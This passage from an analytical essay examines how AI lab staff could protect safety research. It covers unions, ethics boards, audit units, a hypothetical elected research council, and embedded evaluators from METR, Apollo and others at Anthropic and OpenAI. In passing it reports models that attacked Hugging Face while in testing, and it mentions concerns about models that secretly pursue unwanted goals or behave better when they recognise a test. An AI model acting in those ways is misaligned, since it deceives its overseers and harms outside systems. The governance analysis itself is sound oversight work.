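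These aims can support one another. A right to refuse projects on moral grounds would protect a researcher who objects to a model that nobody can monitor as well as one who objects to a weapon. Staff who care little about catastrophic risk could also support slower automation of AI research because they fear losing their jobs.

The aims may still conflict in a negotiation. A majority union has to represent everyone in its group, and if Google offered higher pay and protection from layoffs in return for dropping the ethics body, many members might accept. A smaller group of only safety researchers could more easily hold to its purpose, but it would have less bargaining power.

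A strike by safety researchers also puts less pressure on a company than a strike by the engineers who build its models. If the people who train Gemini stop work, Google loses progress on its main AI product, whereas a strike by those who test it for dangerous abilities halts only the tests and may even let Google launch sooner. Safety researchers therefore gain bargaining power mainly when the company can't release a model without their approval, or when the engineers strike alongside them.

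### Whether they could hold out

Highly paid researchers can afford a long strike, and rivals would hire many of them within days. But the DeepMind union would cover only London, so Google could move some of the work to California. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) suggests that a union might lead Google to slow its investment in Britain. Brookings points out that when people resign because they can't change a company's direction, others take their place.

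AI could become the cheapest replacement for striking researchers. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude was writing the large majority of the code the company adds to its own software, Nolan reports. Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers strike. If nobody can cover for them, the company loses 30% of its research. If AI agents can do two thirds of the strikers' work, it loses only 10% and might decide to wait out the strike. The remaining third could still be the most valuable part, such as choosing which experiments to run, so the strikers' influence might last longer than these percentages imply.

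Alexander thinks AI could start to make researchers obsolete as soon as 2027, and urges them to act soon, whatever they decide, while they are still hard to replace. DeepMind's organisers gave Steinhorn the same reason for unionising now. If they are right, a promise that depends on the threat of a strike will lose its force as the models improve. Staff therefore have a reason to use their influence now to win rights that don't depend on that threat, such as contract terms or seats guaranteed by a company's charter.

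## Designs for a protected safety body, and outside evaluators inside the labs

Staff who won a lasting right over research would still need a body to exercise it, and four published designs offer a starting point. The most familiar is an ethics board, a panel that advises a company on the harm its products could do. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes a safety unit inside the company with protections like those of the Federal Reserve. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a department that checks the company's controls and reports to the directors. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes two bodies to oversee the models a company uses internally, often before selling them.

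| | Ethics board | Independent unit | Internal audit | Two-tier oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The company at first, then usually the existing members | Executives, but the directors must ratify their choices | Directors normally approve the head, who picks the team | The company, or the government for the most capable models |
| Who can remove | Ideally a special majority, for misconduct only | The company, for stated causes only | Directors, in the head's case | Whoever appointed the members, unless the rules prevent it |
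| Who pays | The company, directly or through a trust | A fund set aside in advance | The company | Presumably whoever appointed the members |
| What it sees | What the company shares and what staff reveal | The models, which it tests itself | In principle, everything | A staff team's report on each model |
| What it can stop | Usually nothing | Nothing alone, but directors can act on its reports | Nothing | The company's own use of a model |

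### How the four designs would work

A company can easily bypass an ethics board that only gives advice. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had such a board for policing technology, which met officially twice a year. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the 11 members resigned. The resignations had some effect, since Axon then paused the project, but those members could not apply the same pressure again.

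Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has more protection. Meta funds the board several years in advance through a trust and has agreed by contract to follow its decisions. But if a company breaks a contract like this, a court will usually award compensation rather than order the company to comply. A right in the company's charter, or one attached to a special class of stock, is easier to enforce. An AI company would also have more at stake than Meta does over a few posts, because a decision about a safety paper could prevent a launch.

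Caputo notes that OpenAI's directors rely on a Safety Advisory Group that the chief executive appointed, and proposes that the directors ratify appointments, protect members from removal, and pay them from a fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth. The model is the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and which funds itself with interest from government securities rather than money from Congress.

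The Federal Reserve's funding arrangement would be hard to copy. The Fed needs little from the president to do its work, but a safety unit needs the company's unreleased models and chips. A fund could pay 50 researchers for five years and still leave them unable to run large experiments, so the unit would also need a guaranteed share of computing power.

Caputo acknowledges that American law has been turning against independent agencies because they limit the president's control. This constitutional objection doesn't stop a private company from giving its own staff similar protection by contract.

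Internal audit is already standard at listed companies and banks. The chief audit executive proposes a plan, typically for the next 12 months, and the directors approve it. At an AI lab, auditors can examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls) or the way the company makes decisions. They could help safety researchers most by checking whether the lab keeps its promises. In 2023, for example, an auditor at OpenAI could have measured how much computing power the Superalignment team was getting and reported the figure to the directors every quarter.

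Auditors are less suited to judging whether an unusual research project deserves money, and they can't make anyone pay for it. They can also be misled by good paperwork. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and written policies before its 2017 data breach but had not fixed known flaws. Gomez and colleagues think the best balance is a mixed team of employees and outside specialists, led by an employee who decides which secrets the outsiders may see. A team made up entirely of employees can look as though it is "marking one's own homework", and an outside firm may also want to sell the company other services.

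Release committees may get involved only after a company has been using a model internally for months. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. To address this, Stix and colleagues propose that a staff team test each advanced model before anyone in the company uses it for work, checking in particular whether it secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. The team would set technical limits on the model's use and write a report. A separate board would then decide whether the company could use the model, who could use it and for what.

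The board would have real power, but it would depend on a report written by employees, and their managers could soften that report. Stix and colleagues suggest that the board consult outside experts when it is unsure. They also warn that an external board's power is limited by the rules on who can overrule or disband it, citing what happened to OpenAI's directors in 2023.

### How many companies have such bodies

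*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 AI companies' published policies on catastrophic risk against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Governance scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic, with a median of 20%. Only three companies described oversight of risk by a board committee or something close to it. On that criterion, OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90%, and Anthropic scored 25%.

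Other arrangements were rarer still.

| Arrangement in the published policy | Companies scoring 0% (of 12) | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of managers dedicated to risk | 9 | G42, 90% |
| Executive risk officer | 8 | Anthropic, 75% |
| Internal audit of AI risk | 7 | Microsoft, 50% |
| Oversight body outside the board | 10 | Anthropic, 75% |
| Promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 12 | None |

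A company that copied the best governance commitment from each of the others would score 75%. Other AI companies had already made stronger promises, so a lack of precedent doesn't explain most of the low scores.

The scores measure what companies wrote in one kind of document, so they can be too low or too high. Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance, although it had a launch review forum and two safety councils. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, despite the group's limited independence. Stelling and colleagues say they checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. Some scores are also out of date. Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with METR would probably earn it some credit for not interfering with outside findings.

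### An illustration: a nine-seat research council

None of the four designs lets researchers elect the members. A hypothetical company with 100,000 chips could instead have a nine-member research council. The safety staff would elect five members, the company's other researchers would elect two, and the board of directors would name two. Each member would serve a single three-year term. Only an outside arbitrator could remove a member, and only for misconduct.

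The council controls 5% of the company's computing power and divides it among safety projects. It makes the final decision on whether a safety paper is published, and it hears appeals against dismissal. The company's charter gives the council these powers but no vote on releases.

If revenue disappoints and the chief executive wants to move 2,000 of the council's 5,000 chips to paying customers, the council can refuse because the charter fixes its share of the company's chips. A fixed share also avoids a weakness of the Superalignment pledge, because the council's allocation grows with the company. If the company's stock of chips doubles, the council's allocation rises to 10,000.

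Executives could still get the chips back by changing what counts as safety research. Monitoring the AI agents that customers use is arguably safety work, and it takes a lot of computing power. If the company counted 4,000 chips' worth of monitoring against the council's share, researchers would have only 1,000 left, or 1% of the total, while the official figure stayed at 5%. Executives could also hand over the oldest chips, or freeze hiring until the safety staff were too few to use their share. The charter would need to define safety research narrowly, and an internal auditor would need to check the numbers.

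Suppose a team writes a paper showing that the company's new model behaves better when it can recognise a test, and product managers want to suppress it. The five council members elected by the safety staff can outvote the other four only if all five vote together, so one member who worries about the share price or thinks the paper is weak can change the result. If the council approves the paper, the company has 14 days to remove anything on a short list of secrets. A referee bound by a confidentiality agreement settles any dispute about what belongs on the list.

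These rules protect a finished paper fairly well, so executives would do better to act earlier. They could deny the team access to the new model, or classify the experiment as product testing, which the council doesn't control. They could also launch the model before the paper comes out, since the council has no say over releases. Customers would then learn about the problem only after they had started using the model.

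Suppose the security department accuses the paper's lead author of revealing secrets to an outside evaluator. The company can cut off the author's access immediately, but it must keep paying them and put the charge in writing. Three council members from other teams hear the case in private, and if they find no good cause to fire the author, the author keeps the job.

The council could do much less for a researcher who keeps their job but gets no promotions, new shares or interesting projects. Executives could also close the researcher's whole team, as Texas universities can close a programme, unless the charter gave the council a say in reorganisations. Since council members would have real power over research and staffing, American labour law might treat them as managers and leave them unprotected if they joined a protest.

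All these protections depend on the charter, which the directors and shareholders can change together. At a company like Anthropic, where the founders hold a majority of most shareholder votes, the founders would need only the board's agreement to abolish the council. The company could make this harder by giving the council its own class of stock, as Anthropic did for its trust. Delaware law generally gives the holders of a class a separate vote on changes that would harm their stock's rights. But most founders would probably refuse to give up a power they couldn't take back by themselves.

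### Evaluators with another employer

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI tried a different approach by bringing in embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with staff-like access but are employed by an outside organisation. The company can't dismiss them over an awkward finding, although it can decline to invite them back.

OpenAI began with a small pilot from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who had an escort on site and used devices that never left the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it removed.

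In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made embedded evaluators the first step in a plan to slow AI development, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would give such evaluators "employee-like access". But the companies also wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

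Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on, and announced its agreement with METR on October 15. OpenAI followed on November 16 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models for safety problems. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces much of OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds details about what OpenAI can withhold.

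| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people | Apollo has six people for four months, and Transluce has six weeks |
| Access | Internal systems roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, data and documents, which differ by assessor |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | For Apollo, whatever OpenAI withholds because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
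| Talking to staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Delay | No reported right to delay | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports, but Transluce can't publish results on models OpenAI only uses internally |

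Anthropic's terms are more generous than OpenAI's. Anthropic lets METR say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, provided METR doesn't reveal the missing text. Apollo has a weaker right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

But only METR gets these terms at Anthropic, which has sorted its evaluators into three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

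METR's assignment at OpenAI is much narrower than its assignment at Anthropic. METR will look for bad behaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far using reinforcement learning. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI concedes in its announcement that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed. A second assessment depends on further agreement. An internal auditor would normally start by checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, but Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors will do this.

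### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it for money or operations, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR can probably meet this condition. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million, raised over six months, so it should be able to keep operating if it lost a company's goodwill.

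Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz writes that, according to The Information, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire had turned the idea down. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, helping them find and fix faults during training, and will publish some of what it learns. The arrangement could well make the models safer, but it looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

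OpenAI also supplies the computing power that Apollo and Transluce need for their tests. They could hardly do the work otherwise, because the models can't leave the company. But if an experiment needs more chips than OpenAI expected, the assessor will have to ask OpenAI for them.

### Whether staff can talk to them

The rules on conversations may be the most important part of these agreements for the company's own safety researchers. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that, apart from the excluded categories, staff can share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. A researcher whose manager has shelved a worrying result can therefore tell METR, which may be able to investigate and publish. None of the four designs above would give that researcher such a direct route to the public.

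OpenAI employees have a much narrower route to outside assessors. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI had just dismissed three people partly over their dealings with outside researchers, so an employee with a concern would have good reason to keep quiet.

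Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless it can verify the claim independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong or have a grudge. Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which is a useful safeguard, but readers can't do much with that if they don't know what the claim was.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots", and criticised the lack of access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. The three dismissed researchers also think OpenAI has retreated from Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni said that during his last week at OpenAI he heard auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues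 why such talks were necessary after Altman's public commitment.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said they were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Many companies would refuse to give outsiders any such access. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise but welcomes the programme as a first step. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, is more critical.

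OpenAI's approach has one advantage over Anthropic's in that it involves more organisations. If METR misjudges something at Anthropic, no other evaluator there has the access needed to notice. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests while Apollo looks for OpenAI models that work against their developers, so one may catch something the other misses.

### How much six people can check

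In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports this worry. According to Mother Jones, the three investigators had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

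Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison isn't perfect. Krell points out that a large bank gets whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. A bank also can't choose or dismiss its examiners, because they work for a regulator with legal powers. Anthropic chose METR, and nothing it has announced would prevent it from choosing someone else next year.

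METR has already used its right to publish on an important subject. In November it released a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. NPR writes that the report raised concern about AI systems that build more powerful successors, and some people in the field called for new regulation. The timing may have been unwelcome to Anthropic, which was preparing to list its shares. But one report can't show how the company would react to a finding that threatened a major product.

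### Capture

A safety body can gradually adopt the company's view. Evaluators who want to return may soften their criticism, and auditors who used to work on a safety team may be lenient about controls they helped design. Gomez and colleagues mention cooling-off periods for such auditors. An elected research council has a different weakness, because its members own shares and will return to ordinary jobs under the same executives.

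Splitting up the powers would help. If directors approve the auditor, researchers elect the council and an outside organisation employs the evaluators, executives have to win over three groups with different interests. But the same executives may supply information to all three. Someone outside the company could also choose the evaluators, as a regulator does for banks. Stix and colleagues go further and suggest filling their oversight board with government officials once models become dangerous enough. That would reduce the company's influence, but the government might have its own reasons to want a model quickly, especially for military use.

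### Slowness

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies were releasing a major model roughly every 110 days. An annual audit could therefore miss two or three models. Even a quick review takes six to eight weeks, or up to half the time between releases. Caputo accepts that safety bodies create friction and divert resources from delivering AI's benefits, but thinks any regulation has these drawbacks.

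A company can limit the delay by having the body protect research but not decide on product releases. The nine-seat council could then take a month to approve a paper without delaying a product. The rules would also need to specify what happens if a body misses its deadline. If the paper then stays private, executives can block it by filling the council's schedule with meetings. Publishing the paper automatically would remove that incentive. But when an oversight board is deciding whether a company may use a dangerous model, a missed deadline should probably count as a refusal.

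### Leaks

The companies worry that evaluators will take their secrets to competitors, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's main concern is the architecture of its models. Clubic reports that METR's team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Outside organisations may also have weaker security than the companies. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either incident.

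The risk is manageable for most subjects, because an auditor can read sensitive records in a secure room and leave with only the conclusions. It is hardest to manage for research like Balesni's, where the architecture itself may be dangerous. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval, so METR still needs the company's permission in the most sensitive cases.

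### Experts who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter complain that Anthropic's trustees act for society but answer only to themselves. The same complaint could apply to all these bodies, most clearly to an ethics board that picks its own successors. A research council at least answers to its voters, but they are a few hundred well-paid specialists whose views on acceptable risk may differ a lot from the public's.

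The objection is weaker when the experts can only publish findings and have no say over releases, because other scientists can then check whether they were right. Executives who suppress a finding aren't accountable to the public either, and nobody outside can correct them. Caputo still prefers oversight by an elected government to any internal body, but says companies should set up the protected unit if they want to regulate themselves.

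### Rivals without such bodies

A careful company could fall behind a careless one, though the computing power it directly gives up may be small. Suppose two companies have the same number of chips, and one gives 5% to protected safety research while the other gives 1%. The first has 95% left for everything else and the second has 99%, a gap of about 4%. If computing power grows fourfold each year, as Anthropic's spending on it has, that gap equals about 11 days of growth.

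The larger losses would come from the researchers' findings. A published paper might help a competitor fix the same fault for free, or lead customers to choose a company that looks safer because it publishes nothing. Letting researchers publish may help a company attract good scientists, although that advantage would matter less if rivals offered ten times the pay.

A common rule would remove most of this disadvantage. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the White House accord on AI already commits OpenAI to independent assessments of its safety controls. Anthropic has signed the accord too. OpenAI says its November programme supports that commitment, although the programme uses approved lists of staff and excludes access to Slack. An accord that requires an assessment but does not define what the assessor may see or publish still lets a company gain an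 advantage by showing its assessor less.
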